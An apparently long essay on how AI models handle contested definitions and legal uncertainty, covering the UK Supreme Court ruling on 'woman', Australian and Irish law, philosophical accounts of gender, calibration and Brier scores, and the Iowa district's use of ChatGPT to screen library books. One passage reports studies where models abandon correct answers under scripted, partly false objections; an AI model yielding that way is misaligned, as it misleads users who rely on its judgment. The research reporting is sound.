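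As with couriers, both rulings can be correct where they apply. But few couriers take the word "contractor" as an insult, whereas many people on each side of the argument about "woman" think the other side's use of the word does moral harm. A court ruling is unlikely to change their minds.

### What the UK Supreme Court decided

A 2018 Scottish law set a target for women to hold half of the non-executive seats on public boards. Under the Scottish Government's guidance, trans women counted toward this target if they had a gender recognition certificate, which changes a person's legal sex under the Gender Recognition Act 2004. For Women Scotland, a feminist campaign group, argued that the guidance was unlawful. Both sides accepted that "woman" had the same meaning in the Scottish law as in the Equality Act 2010, Britain's main anti-discrimination law, so the judges had to interpret that Act.

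The two statutes were hard to reconcile. Under the 2004 Act, a certificate changes a person's sex "for all purposes", subject to exceptions and to other legislation. The 2010 Act defines a woman as a female of any age and has no provision on how a certificate affects that definition. The first judge to hear the challenge thought the wording of the 2004 Act "could scarcely be clearer" and ruled for the government. In *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025), five Supreme Court justices unanimously disagreed, holding that "sex", "man" and "woman" in the 2010 Act refer to biological sex, by which they meant a person's sex at birth.

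The justices thought that the Act's rules on pregnancy and maternity could only refer to biological sex, and they saw no good reason to give "woman" a different meaning in other sections. They also reasoned that if a certificate changed a person's sex under the Act, trans people with a certificate would have different rights from those without one. Employers and women's hostels could not tell the two groups apart, because they cannot ask whether someone has a certificate.

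The regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), favoured the reading that gave effect to gender recognition certificates. But it had told the government that this reading caused practical problems and had asked for legislation to fix them. The justices took those problems as a sign that the reading was wrong. One could also conclude that Parliament had written an awkward law and that only Parliament should fix it.

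The justices wrote that it was not their role to adjudicate public arguments about the meaning of gender or sex, or to define "woman" outside the 2010 Act. The 2004 Act remains in force, so a trans woman with a certificate is legally a woman for the purposes it governs but a man under the 2010 Act. Trans people also keep their protection against discrimination. For example, if a sales manager rejects a trans woman for a job because he takes her for a biological woman, she can sue for sex discrimination.

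The ruling directly changed the legal position of fairly few people. According to figures quoted in the judgment, 8,464 people had obtained a certificate by June 2024, compared with roughly 116,000 trans people in Great Britain. The law already treated trans people without a certificate as their sex at birth. UK Labour Law Blog's *The UK Supreme Court judgment has brought much needed confusion* (2025) even argues that the ruling did not change discrimination law.

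### What is still open in Britain

The regulator, the EHRC, has changed its advice. The House of Commons Library's *Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of "sex" in the Equality Act* (2026) records that in 2011 the EHRC told single-sex services to treat trans people according to the gender in which they present. By 2022 its position was that a gender recognition certificate changes a person's sex under the Act, although services could still exclude trans people if that was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

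A new code of practice for services took effect on 5 August 2026, according to Business Wales' *Services Code of Practice comes into force*. Scottish Legal News' *EHRC code on single-sex spaces comes into force across Britain* explains that, under the code, providers should organise single-sex facilities such as toilets by biological sex.

Good Law Project's *'Forced to live my life in fear'* (2026), from a campaign group that supports the claimants, reports that a sexual violence support service in Leeds and two trans women have gone to court to challenge part of the code. The code warns that a women's service that admits trans women is very likely to be discriminating unless it opens to everyone, and the claimants argue that this gets the law wrong. The Supreme Court settled who is a woman under the Act, but people can still disagree about what follows for a service that wants to admit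 women and trans women together.

Baker McKenzie's *Updated EHRC services code now in effect* (2026) says that the code is not an authoritative statement of the law, though parties can use it as evidence in court. A model should therefore present the definition as settled and the warning about mixed services as the regulator's view. It should also tell anyone who runs such a service about the challenge.

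### Australia and Ireland

In February 2021 Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman, joined Giggle, an Australian social networking app for women, after software classified her selfie as female. Months later Giggle's founder, Sally Grover, looked at the photograph, took her to be a man and blocked her. A judge held in 2024 that this was indirect discrimination. In *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia found two acts of direct discrimination on the ground of gender identity and raised her compensation from 10,000 to 20,000 Australian dollars. On 10 September the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026), whose author was disappointed by the refusal.

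Much of the contrast with Britain comes from the legislation. Until 2013, Australia's Sex Discrimination Act defined a woman as a member of the female sex, which is close to the British definition. Parliament then repealed the definition to prevent a narrow reading that would deny trans women protection, and banned discrimination based on gender identity.

The court's ruling was narrower than a declaration that all trans women are women. Justice Perry did not decide what "sex" means in the Act. The other two judges, Abraham and Kennett, needed to know whether Tickle was a woman to compare her treatment with that of a woman who had a different gender identity. They wrote that the answer depends partly on why someone is asking, and that they were not asking for a scientific, ideological, political or religious purpose.

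Abraham and Kennett followed a 1993 case about a wife's pension and held that the ordinary meaning of "woman" covers a trans woman who has had surgery. They did not decide whether it covers one who has not. Tickle's amended birth certificate did not settle the question under federal law. The parties did not argue about the Act's general exemptions, such as the one for sports in which strength matters.

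Ireland's Gender Recognition Act 2015 lets adults change their legal gender by declaring that they intend to live in the new gender for the rest of their lives, without a diagnosis or surgery. A trans woman with an Irish gender recognition certificate is legally a woman for most purposes, with exceptions such as in parenthood and inheritance. Irish equality law still allows some separate services for men and women where privacy is at stake, so her access to a women's changing room may not depend on the certificate alone.

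An answer about "the UK" can be too broad as well, since most of the Equality Act does not extend to Northern Ireland.

### What philosophers think a woman is

On the biological account, a woman is an adult human female. Alex Byrne defends this view in *Are Women Adult Human Females?* (2020), partly by arguing that English has words for the adult females of many species, such as "ewe" and "doe", so we should expect it to have one for our own, and "woman" is the obvious candidate. Critics reply that this describes one common use of the word and neglects others, since people call someone a woman every day without knowing anything about her reproductive anatomy. Some intersex conditions also make a person's sex hard to classify, although a category can have difficult cases and still be biological.

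In 2000, Sally Haslanger instead asked which concept of woman would best help people understand and end injustice. She treated being a woman as a social position, and defined women as people whom society systematically subordinates because of real or imagined bodily features that others take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.

Haslanger's account includes trans women whom others take to be female, but not those whom others take to be male. It also implies that a female person who escaped subordination altogether would not be a woman. Haslanger accepts this implication because she hopes the subordinate social position she describes will disappear. Her critics take the implication as a sign that she has described something other than women.

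Katharine Jenkins objected in 2016 that an account that leaves out some trans women is itself unjust. She proposed a second sense of "woman", of equal standing, based on gender identity, which she describes as an internal "map" for navigating social life as someone whom others class as a woman. Elizabeth Barnes has since argued that some women with severe cognitive disabilities may have no such map, so an account based only on identity would exclude them.

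Another view is that the word has several legitimate uses. Jennifer Saul explored a version of it in 2012, in which the standards for counting as a woman vary with the context. A doctor who organises cervical screening might need a different standard from a women's book club. Saul worried that, on this view, a trans woman who calls herself a woman would speak truly by her own standards, but someone who denied it would also speak truly by theirs. Esa Díaz-León replied that the moral and practical facts of the situation fix the right standard, whatever the speaker believes. The two speakers would then really disagree, though people may still argue about which facts matter most.

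Some of these arguments look like metalinguistic negotiation over how people should use "woman". Defenders of the biological account can reject that description because they think the word already has a meaning and that the other side gets it wrong.

### Why neither meaning overrules the other

The Supreme Court had authority over the meaning of a word in an Act of Parliament and disclaimed anything wider. No court can refute Byrne's or Haslanger's account of what a woman is. Citing the ruling as proof that trans women are not women is the same mistake as citing *Nix v. Hedden*, which classed tomatoes as vegetables for tariff purposes, to prove to a botanist that a tomato is not a fruit.

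It is equally wrong to tell a British employer that a trans woman counts as a woman under the Equality Act because her colleagues regard her as one. Even if everyone in Britain began using the word that way, the Act would keep its present meaning until Parliament amended it or the Supreme Court departed from its own decision.

Social usage affects the law only where the law allows it to. Abraham and Kennett accepted that a change in a word's ordinary meaning after a statute is passed may affect how the statute applies. They cited a case in which an Australian court gave "man" in a 1961 marriage law the meaning it had in 1999. A change in Australian usage could therefore matter to a future judge there, whereas a similar change in Britain would mainly be an argument for new legislation.

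People can also object to how a legal decision was reached. *Who Is a Man and Who Is a Woman?*, an article on the British ruling, makes a preliminary case for consulting everyone affected before contentious decisions. Even if that is right, employers have to follow the ruling in the meantime. A model can report both points without endorsing either.

### Legal questions and social questions

Suppose a user asks, "Is a trans woman legally a woman in Britain?" A good answer would be: "Under the Equality Act 2010, which covers discrimination, she isn't. The Supreme Court held in April 2025 that 'woman' in that Act means a biological woman, which excludes trans women even if they have a gender recognition certificate. A certificate does change a trans woman's legal sex for some other purposes, such as her birth certificate. Are you asking about a job, a service or a document?"

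The ruling doesn't answer a user who asks only, "Are trans women women?" Developers' rules on divisive topics favour explaining the main positions over giving the model's own opinion, and a refusal would leave the user no better informed. The model could reply: "People disagree, partly because they use the word to mean different things. Some mean adult human females and say no, while others mean people who live or identify as women and say yes. Courts have ruled on what the word means in particular laws, but those rulings don't settle how people should use it elsewhere. I can go through the best arguments for either view."

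Some people on both sides will find that reply evasive. To someone who thinks the answer is obvious, a neutral description looks like a concession to people who are wrong. This is a real drawback, but I think neutrality is still the better choice when one system answers millions of people who have not asked it to choose for them.

### When the user has chosen a definition

A researcher might tell the model that "women" in her paper means people registered female at birth, while a club secretary might write that the word includes trans women. The model can use either definition without arguing about it. The Supreme Court similarly took its terminology, including "trans woman", from the Scottish Government's written case and then ruled against that government.

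A user's definition cannot replace one that the law imposes. If the secretary's club is in Leeds, the model can draft her membership rules as she wishes but should add that the Equality Act uses "woman" differently. According to Good Law Project, the code allows associations such as Girlguiding to include trans women but treats services differently, so the model should ask which kind of organisation the club is. The question has practical consequences for groups such as Girls on the Go, which runs women's book clubs and singalong cinema nights. It says that in September 2026, soon after the code took effect, it received an email threatening legal action over its inclusive policy.

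A definition can also assume the conclusion. If a user defines women as adult human females and asks for a proof that trans women are not women, the proof is short and won't persuade anyone who rejects the definition. The same is true of a proof that trans women are women if it defines a woman as anyone who identifies as one. The model can write either proof and note in a sentence that the conclusion depends on the definition.

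### When neutral wording is disputed

The two sides describe the same rulings in different words. A leaflet from For Women Scotland (2025) refers to "men who identify as women (transwomen)". Good Law Project writes about "trans women" and "cis men". "Cis" is short for "cisgender" and describes someone whose gender identity matches their sex at birth. ADF International's *Australian court dismisses appeal to uphold biological reality* (2026) calls Tickle "he", although the judges used female pronouns. Grover rejects the word "cisgender", and some trans people find "biological male" offensive.

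A model can explain how it is using a disputed term, even though no vocabulary will satisfy everyone. Justice Perry explained at the start of her reasons that she would use "cisgender" in a purely descriptive way, and acknowledged that one side contested the term. A model can do the same in a clause. It can also use the judges' terms when reporting a ruling and quote campaigners when reporting their views.

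Naming the feature that matters often helps. "People registered female at birth" is clear in a question about official records. A screening invitation addressed only to "people with a cervix" may confuse someone who does not know the word "cervix", so "women and anyone else with a cervix" is probably better.

Pronouns are harder to avoid. If a user calls Tickle "he" and asks how much compensation the court awarded, the model can give the figure and use her surname instead of a pronoun. It does not need to correct the user first.

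### How models handle contested topics

Two prominent tests from 2025 measured political slant in general, and neither focused on the word "woman". Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, thought nearly all the models leaned left. They saw less slant when the researchers had told the models to be neutral.

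In November 2025 Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which tested whether models helped both political sides equally well, using 1,350 pairs of requests written from opposing positions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 95% and 97%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models as the main grader. Developers have since released newer versions of all these systems.

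A model could do well on both tests and still get the Equality Act wrong. A more informative test would ask the same legal question in each side's vocabulary, for instance about "a trans woman with a certificate" and then about "a man with a certificate that says he is female". The tone of the two answers might reasonably differ a little, but their account of the law should be identical.

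## Stating uncertainty in a form people can use

Suppose a woman lives in a tiny house built on a trailer, which has stood in her brother's garden for two years. She asks a model whether it is a "building" under local law, because a building needs a permit and a trailer doesn't. If the model replied "It's unclear", that might be true, but she wouldn't learn what is unclear or how to find out more.

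### Four sources of doubt

The model might be unsure about the facts of the nurse's situation, what the law means, which law applies, or whether it knows the law well enough. It should word each of these doubts differently, because each would be resolved in a different way.

| Source of doubt | What the model could write | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's facts | "You haven't said whether the house is connected to mains water. If it is, a court is more likely to call it a building." | The user's reply |
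| What the law means | "The state's building code doesn't mention houses on wheels, and two trial judges have disagreed about them." | A higher court or the legislature |
| Which law applies | "The city and the county have different rules, and I can't tell which side of the boundary the garden is on." | A map or the planning office |
| The model's knowledge | "The county may have its own rule for tiny houses, but I haven't seen it." | The text of the rule |

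A missing country leaves doubt about which law applies, and a change after the training cutoff leaves doubt about the model's knowledge.

Unsettled law is easy to confuse with law the model has no information about. If the county adopted a clear rule last year and the model has no information about it, "the law is unclear" is false, and the nurse might pay a lawyer for an answer that is on the county's website. If two judges have disagreed and the model answers "I don't know the rule", she will look for a rule that doesn't exist.

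The model can leave out a doubt that makes no difference to the user. If the judges disagreed only about houses that their owners regularly tow away, the nurse doesn't need to hear about the disagreement, because hers hasn't moved in two years.

### What a probability means before a court has ruled

The model could also tell the nurse that there is a 70% chance her house is a building. But no court has ruled on her house, so it isn't obvious what the 70% refers to.

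Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, gave one answer in his 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*. He defined the law as predictions of what courts will do, and advised students to look at it as would a "bad man" who cares only about what the courts will do to him. On this view, the 70% is a forecast that courts would call the house a building in about seven out of ten disputes like the nurse's.

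The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that even hard cases usually have right answers. In *Hard Cases* (1975), he imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited skill and patience, who looks for the decision that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. Real judges can miss that answer, but they must look for it rather than make one up. On Dworkin's view, 70% expresses confidence that "building" is the right answer, whatever a court later decides.

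The two probabilities can differ widely. A lawyer might be 70% confident that the house is a building but only 20% confident of winning that argument, because the local judge has always sided with trailer owners.

Hart objected to predictive theories of law like Holmes's because a judge who asks what the law is can't be trying to predict their own decision. That is a serious problem for a theory of law, but a forecast can still be useful to the nurse, who isn't a judge. Dworkin's critics point out that good lawyers keep disagreeing about hard cases and nobody can prove who is right. Dworkin replied that a legal claim can be true even if nobody can prove it. If Hart was right about the penumbra of unclear cases, some of these questions have no answer until someone decides them, and until then only a forecast makes sense.

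A model should normally forecast how a court would rule, because later rulings can show whether the forecast was accurate. It should make clear that this is a forecast, for example by saying "I think a court would probably call it a building." It should keep the forecast separate from any view about which side has the better argument, because a user who wants to challenge the local judge's approach on appeal needs the arguments more than the forecast.

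### Calibration and the Brier score

People can check forecasts only across many cases, because a single ruling against a 70% forecast doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. *CALIBER* (2026) defines a confidence estimate as calibrated if predictions made with confidence p are correct with probability p, so a calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions turn out to be correct about 70% of the time.

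The Brier score measures how far a set of forecasts was from the outcomes. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives the formula as B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)², where pᵢ is the stated probability and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose courts decide five disputes over whether a tiny house is a building, and rule that it is in three.

| Forecaster | Penalty for each of the three "yes" cases | Penalty for each of the two "no" cases | Brier score |
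|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Always says 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Says 80% for the "yes" cases and 30% for the "no" cases | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The forecaster who always says 60% does better than the one who always says 100%, and is perfectly calibrated on these five cases. But that forecaster can't tell the cases apart, and would say 60% both to the nurse and to someone who tows a caravan to the coast every weekend.

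*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) shows this difference by splitting the Brier score into three parts: reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on how mixed the outcomes are, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three forecasters. Reliability is the error from stating probabilities that don't match the outcomes. It is 0.16 for "always 100%" and zero for "always 60%". Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates cases that turn out differently. It is zero for both, because each gives the same probability every time. The last forecaster has a reliability error of 0.06, so it is slightly worse calibrated than "always 60%", but its resolution of 0.24 makes it much more useful.

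The score also rewards honesty, because exaggerating and hedging both make a forecaster's expected score worse. If a forecaster believes the chance of a yes is q but states p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

Models often state their confidence poorly even when their internal activity contains better information. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compared the stated confidence of two reasoning models with estimates from a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. The probe's estimates were almost perfectly calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the stated confidence was systematically too high. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models did not decline to answer more often when the penalty for wrong answers rose, although their confidence was still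 a usable signal for deciding when to decline. Neither result comes from legal questions, but both suggest that developers could improve how models express doubt without teaching them more law.

Legal forecasts are hard to score because most disputes never reach a ruling. Parties tend to settle when the answer is obvious, as George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984, so the cases judges decide are harder to call than average. A model well calibrated on reported cases may therefore be underconfident about ordinary disputes.

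### The same question asked twenty times

Rewording a question can change a model's answer, as the insurance experiment on ordinary meaning showed. The answer can also change when the wording stays the same.

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US federal appeals cases in which the judges had split two to one. They had a model summarize the facts and each side's arguments, with the names changed. They then asked three models who should win each case, repeating the question 20 times per model with settings meant to make the output as repeatable as possible. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

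A legal expert reviewed pairs of conflicting answers from the same model and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The answers conflicted because the model weighed the arguments differently each time. In one free-speech case, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models' answers to that question varied. Three human judges had also disagreed about each of these cases.

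Inconsistent answers from a model are not a reliable warning that the law is unsettled. All three models gave inconsistent answers on only 24 questions, compared with about 11 or 12 expected by chance, so most of the instability came from the individual model rather than the question. A consistent answer is not much of a guarantee either. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on nearly nine questions in ten, yet it agreed with the court only 53% of the time. No model could have scored very high, because the condensed cases gave both sides' arguments equal strength, but a user who saw 20 identical replies would have expected a higher rate of agreement.

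Researchers use repeated answers to measure a model's confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), for example, treats agreement among those answers as the model's confidence. This is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes the agreement for the probability that the answer is right.

In a larger test, consistency depended on the kind of task. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) reports on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each of which did every task 1,000 times. Two responses counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched. On complex tasks, the models were 97% to 100% consistent on multiple-choice questions about legal knowledge, 17% to 61% when they applied the law to new facts, and below 26% when they had to find and cite authorities. On simpler versions,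 consistency in applying the law rose to between 62% and 92%. Deciding whether a category covers a new kind of thing means applying law to facts, so it helps to ask about one category and one law at a time.

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) later found the same problem in a narrower task. Researchers had a model list the legal issues in 50 court judgments twice, with identical settings. The two runs matched with an F1 score of 78.3%, where 100% is a perfect match. The model's lists matched a human expert's about equally well, so some of its apparent disagreement with the expert was randomness in its own output.

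Newer general-purpose models are still not fully reliable, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that the five best models got 96% to 98% of simple questions right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a question counted as correct only if they answered it and its close variants correctly on every try. Most of the remaining mistakes involved images, so the figure may be weak evidence of how reliable the models are on legal questions.

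Users can also argue a model out of its answer. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models on classifying items such as toxic posts and AI-written text, using items chosen because models were likely to be unsure about them. Repeating the request or changing it trivially altered 2% to 9% of the verdicts, while scripted objections altered 25% to 71%. When an item had a correct answer, models switched away from it far more often than towards it. One effective objection falsely claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed.

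If the nurse replies "Are you sure? My neighbour says it's a trailer", the model's forecast should not change unless the neighbour has supplied a new fact or source. It helps if the model's earlier answer included what would change the forecast, such as a county exemption for anything with wheels.

### How often models guess

A model that doesn't know the county's rule can say so or make one up. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, instead of admitting that it didn't know, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its rate is 50%, although only a fifth of its replies were false.

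In September 2026 the firm reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. When GPT-6 Astra didn't get a question right, it still gave a wrong answer about half the time. Accuracy is measured separately, and a model can be very accurate and still guess whenever it doesn't know. In November Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on an updated version of the test. In its overall index of models, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on this test twice the weight of avoiding hallucinations.

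A model can have a low rate without being useful. In early September Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably knew little and presumably declined most of the questions it couldn't answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. The test also covers only questions with known answers, so it measures how well a model recognises gaps in its own knowledge, not how well it recognises unsettled law.

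An AI system that can't find a source can say so and still answer the question. Vals AI (2025) compared AI tools for legal research and found that ChatGPT sometimes reported that it couldn't find a particular judgment or law but still answered from its existing knowledge. Some of these answers earned partial credit. Such an answer is more useful than an invented citation or a refusal, provided the admission comes first.

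### Disclaimers and specific flags

Developers have often handled legal questions by adding a standard warning. In August 2023, Cheong, Xia and colleagues asked 20 legal experts, nearly all in the United States, how a chatbot should respond to realistic questions from the public (*(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, 2024). The experts could choose among seven kinds of response or write their own. None chose the content warning, and few wanted the chatbot to recommend what to do. Most preferred responses that gave relevant information, and many liked the idea of the chatbot asking about missing facts, as a lawyer would at a first meeting.

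The experts wanted chatbots to give some caveats, for instance that they were working from incomplete information and that the conversation lacked the legal protection of one with a lawyer. Users can act on these caveats. The nurse can supply the missing facts, or leave out something she wouldn't want a court to read.

Some of the experts would have gone much further and banned predictions about how a case would end. Several also thought chatbots should avoid applying a law to a user's situation, which they counted as legal opinion. Cheong and colleagues compare this with guidance for court staff in Texas, who may explain what a "certificate of service" is but may not tell a caller whether neighbours who leave their children alone all day are committing child neglect. The neglect question is about whether a category covers certain facts, so under that rule a model couldn't answer the nurse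 either.

There are good reasons for the rule, since court clerks have to stay neutral and many US states forbid unlicensed people from giving legal advice. But the workshops took place when GPT-4 was the leading model, and the experts who used AI more were more open to detailed, personal answers. No members of the public took part, and someone who can't afford a lawyer might well prefer a clearly labelled forecast to a list of statutes.

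Evidence on how warnings affect readers is limited. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short passages of financial, medical and AI-related information. The passages had no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. Placement didn't significantly change how much people felt the disclaimer had influenced them, and some trusted a passage more because they saw its warning about AI errors as a sign of honesty. However, people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as everyone else did, so this question can't have measured influence well.

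A larger experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in 2024 tested how 404 participants answering medical questions responded to uncertainty expressed within an AI's answers. When a fictional AI search engine began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The distinction is useful in legal answers, where a model should reserve "it's not clear" for unsettled law and say "I'm not sure" when its own knowledge is uncertain.

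Specific flags can mislead as well. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises experiments in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust even though the sources barely supported the answer. None of these studies directly compares a generic disclaimer with a flag for one particular doubt in a legal answer. The main argument for specific flags is therefore that people can act on them. The nurse who reads "I haven't seen the county's rules" knows to look for those rules, whereas "This may be inaccurate" gives her nothing to check.

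### A record behind the answer

A short answer can't show everything it depends on. Kuzma's *Jurisdiction-Sensitive Legal AI* (2026) proposes that a legal AI system produce a structured record of its argument along with its conclusion. The record would cover the sources, their order of authority, the dates when they are valid, the burden of proof, the procedure and any "defeaters".

A defeater is something that stops a rule from giving its usual result. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024) gives three examples: a special exception, a conflicting rule of higher rank, and a reason to treat the precedent behind the rule as different from the present case. The nurse's record might contain:

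- **Conclusion:** probably a building; no binding ruling.
- **Sources:** the state building code; two trial court rulings that disagree.
- **Authority:** the code is binding; the rulings are only persuasive for other judges.
- **Dates:** code amended in 2021, rulings from 2023 and 2025, all checked on 5 December 2026.
- **Possible defeaters:** a county exemption for trailers; evidence that the house moves regularly.

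Kuzma argues that marking only the conclusion discards this information. Two systems might both conclude that the house is a building, one from the current code and the other from a version repealed years ago. A test that compares conclusions with an answer key would mark both as correct, although the second system was right only by luck. Kuzma instead proposes using 14 criteria to check the fields of the record against the requirements of the particular legal system. If no possible record passes, the system should report that, which is more informative than picking whichever conclusion scores highest.

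Some of these checks suit software. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) formalizes which earlier decisions bind a court, and how a decision loses its force when a court with the power to overrule it does so. Other checks need legal judgment. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) warns that a clause read apart from the rest of its statute can suggest a rule that doesn't exist, because the conditions may be in another section. A record that quotes such a clause accurately, with the right date, could still be wrong about the law.

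Models may also fill in the fields badly. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that legal models had trouble judging whether a retrieved citation was helpful or misleading, and were overconfident when researchers altered the context. Kuzma applied the framework to documented failures of legal AI but didn't test whether it makes answers more accurate or easier to use. A neat record might increase trust in a weak answer, as citations can. For now, it is most clearly useful in review, where a lawyer or auditor can see which field is wrong. The nurse needs only the conclusion and the one or two entries most likely to change it, and she can ask for the rest.

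### Too much hedging and too little

When a model hedges too little, the result is often ambiguity collapse, and the user may never learn there was another reading. The nurse might skip the permit and get a fine. The harm from too much hedging is harder to see. If the nurse gets the same cautions as someone who asks whether a brick bungalow is a building, she can't tell that her case is the doubtful one. She may also give up and ask someone more confident who knows less.

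People interpret vague words about probability differently. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of estimates in the 1950s, asked colleagues what odds they had meant by "a serious possibility" in a report they had all approved. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Numbers avoid that confusion, but "73%" implies a precision that no model has about a question only two judges have considered. A rough estimate, such as "more likely than not, perhaps two in three", is usually more honest. An exact figure needs evidence, such as a count of past rulings on similar facts.

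How much a doubt matters depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a permit costs $300, the fine for an unpermitted building is $5,000, and an inspector is coming next month. The permit is the cheaper choice if the chance that the house counts as a building is above 300 ÷ 5,000, or 6%. The nurse should probably apply even if the model thinks she would win in court, and arguing over whether the chance is 60% or 70% would waste her time. The model can show her this simple arithmetic and leave the choice to her, although two of the experts Cheong and colleagues consulted wanted chatbots to avoid weighing risks against rewards in this way.

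A vague answer to the nurse might read: "Whether a tiny house is a building depends on many factors, including local laws and your circumstances. Laws may change, and this is not legal advice. Please consult a qualified professional." All of this is true, but it would fit almost any question about any building.

If she has mentioned the mains water, the costs and the inspector, a usable answer would be: "I think a court would probably call your house a building, because it has mains water and hasn't moved for two years. But the state code doesn't mention houses on wheels, and two trial judges have disagreed about them. I haven't seen the county's rules, but its planning office should be able to tell you whether trailers are exempt. If they aren't, I'd buy the $300 permit rather than risk a $5,000 fine."

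## Acting when the label is unsettled

In the summer of 2023, school staff in Mason City, Iowa, asked ChatGPT which of their library books described a "sex act". A new state law, Senate File 496, allowed school libraries to hold only "age-appropriate" material, which it defined to exclude anything with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". The staff had to either keep or remove each book, so an explanation of both sides of the question would not have been enough.

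### The Iowa library screening

According to Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023), Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent of an Iowa school district, and other administrators started with a list of commonly challenged books and dropped those challenged for reasons other than sex. For each remaining title in the district's libraries, they asked ChatGPT, "Does [book] contain a description or depiction of a sex act?" and put the book into storage if the answer was yes. *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (Pendharkar, 2023) reports that they checked roughly 50 books this way and removed 19, including *Beloved*, *The Handmaid's Tale* and *Friday Night Lights*, a non-fiction account of a Texas high school football team.

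Exman said it wasn't feasible to read every book, and that she wanted to protect teachers, who could face discipline under the law. The state had given the district no guidance. But the penalties would not start until January 2024, and a first violation would bring only a written warning. Under the district's procedure for disputed books, a committee would also meet within two weeks of a complaint and make a recommendation within five school days of meeting. The superintendent, Pat Hamilton, told Pendharkar that keeping a book on a committee's advice could still break the law. That is true, but a committee could have helped decide whether the law covered the book.

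ChatGPT's answers also varied. According to The Inquirer's *An Iowa school district used ChatGPT* (2023), a reporter asked nearly the same question about *Friday Night Lights* and got a "no", although the district's screenshots showed a "yes". Popular Science asked a looser question, whether any of the 19 books contained "explicit or sexual scenes". ChatGPT listed four as explicit, six as having mature themes that were not necessarily explicit, and nine as having little or no explicit content. Because the wording differed, these figures don't give an error rate, but they do show that ChatGPT put some books in a middle group when the question allowed it.

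Much of the doubt was about the word "description". A novel can narrate a rape, hint at it or mention it in a single word. Penguin Random House's *Third Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which four other publishers joined, sorts nine books that Iowa schools removed. The publishers place five clearly outside the law, including *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which uses words such as "raped" without describing the act. They concede that three are inside it, including Maya Angelou's *I Know Why the Caged Bird Sings*. They consider the ninth, Jodi Picoult's *Nineteen Minutes*, outside the law but "closer to the line". The publishers want the books back, so their sorting isn't neutral, but even they found one of the nine hard to place. Mason City had removed both the Angelou and the Picoult after the same one-word answer, so someone who saw only a list of 19 yeses could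 not have told which books deserved a second look.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the Bible to show how a yes-or-no answer hides a borderline case. The example fits Iowa poorly because legislators exempted the Bible and other religious texts from the state's school book ban, according to Little Village's *Legal challenge to Iowa’s school book ban enters a new phase*. So even a correct answer about whether the Bible describes a sex act would not have determined whether a school had to remove it.

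Staff then looked for the passages themselves, using review websites for 13 of the books and reading some or all of the other six. In The Inquirer's *Iowa schools will reverse ‘Friday Night Lights’ ban after backlash* (2023), Exman said three of the 19 would return: *Friday Night Lights*, *Killing Mr. Griffin* and *The Absolutely True Diary of a Part-Time Indian*. Staff checked only the flagged books, so they could not find any that had wrongly received a "no".

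### What became of the law

In December 2023, district judge Stephen Locher stopped Iowa from enforcing its school book restrictions. An appeals court lifted his order in August 2024, and he issued another in March 2025. JURIST's *US federal judge stops enforcement of Iowa school book ban again* reports one of his main objections, that the law required schools to remove books without weighing their literary, political, artistic or scientific value.

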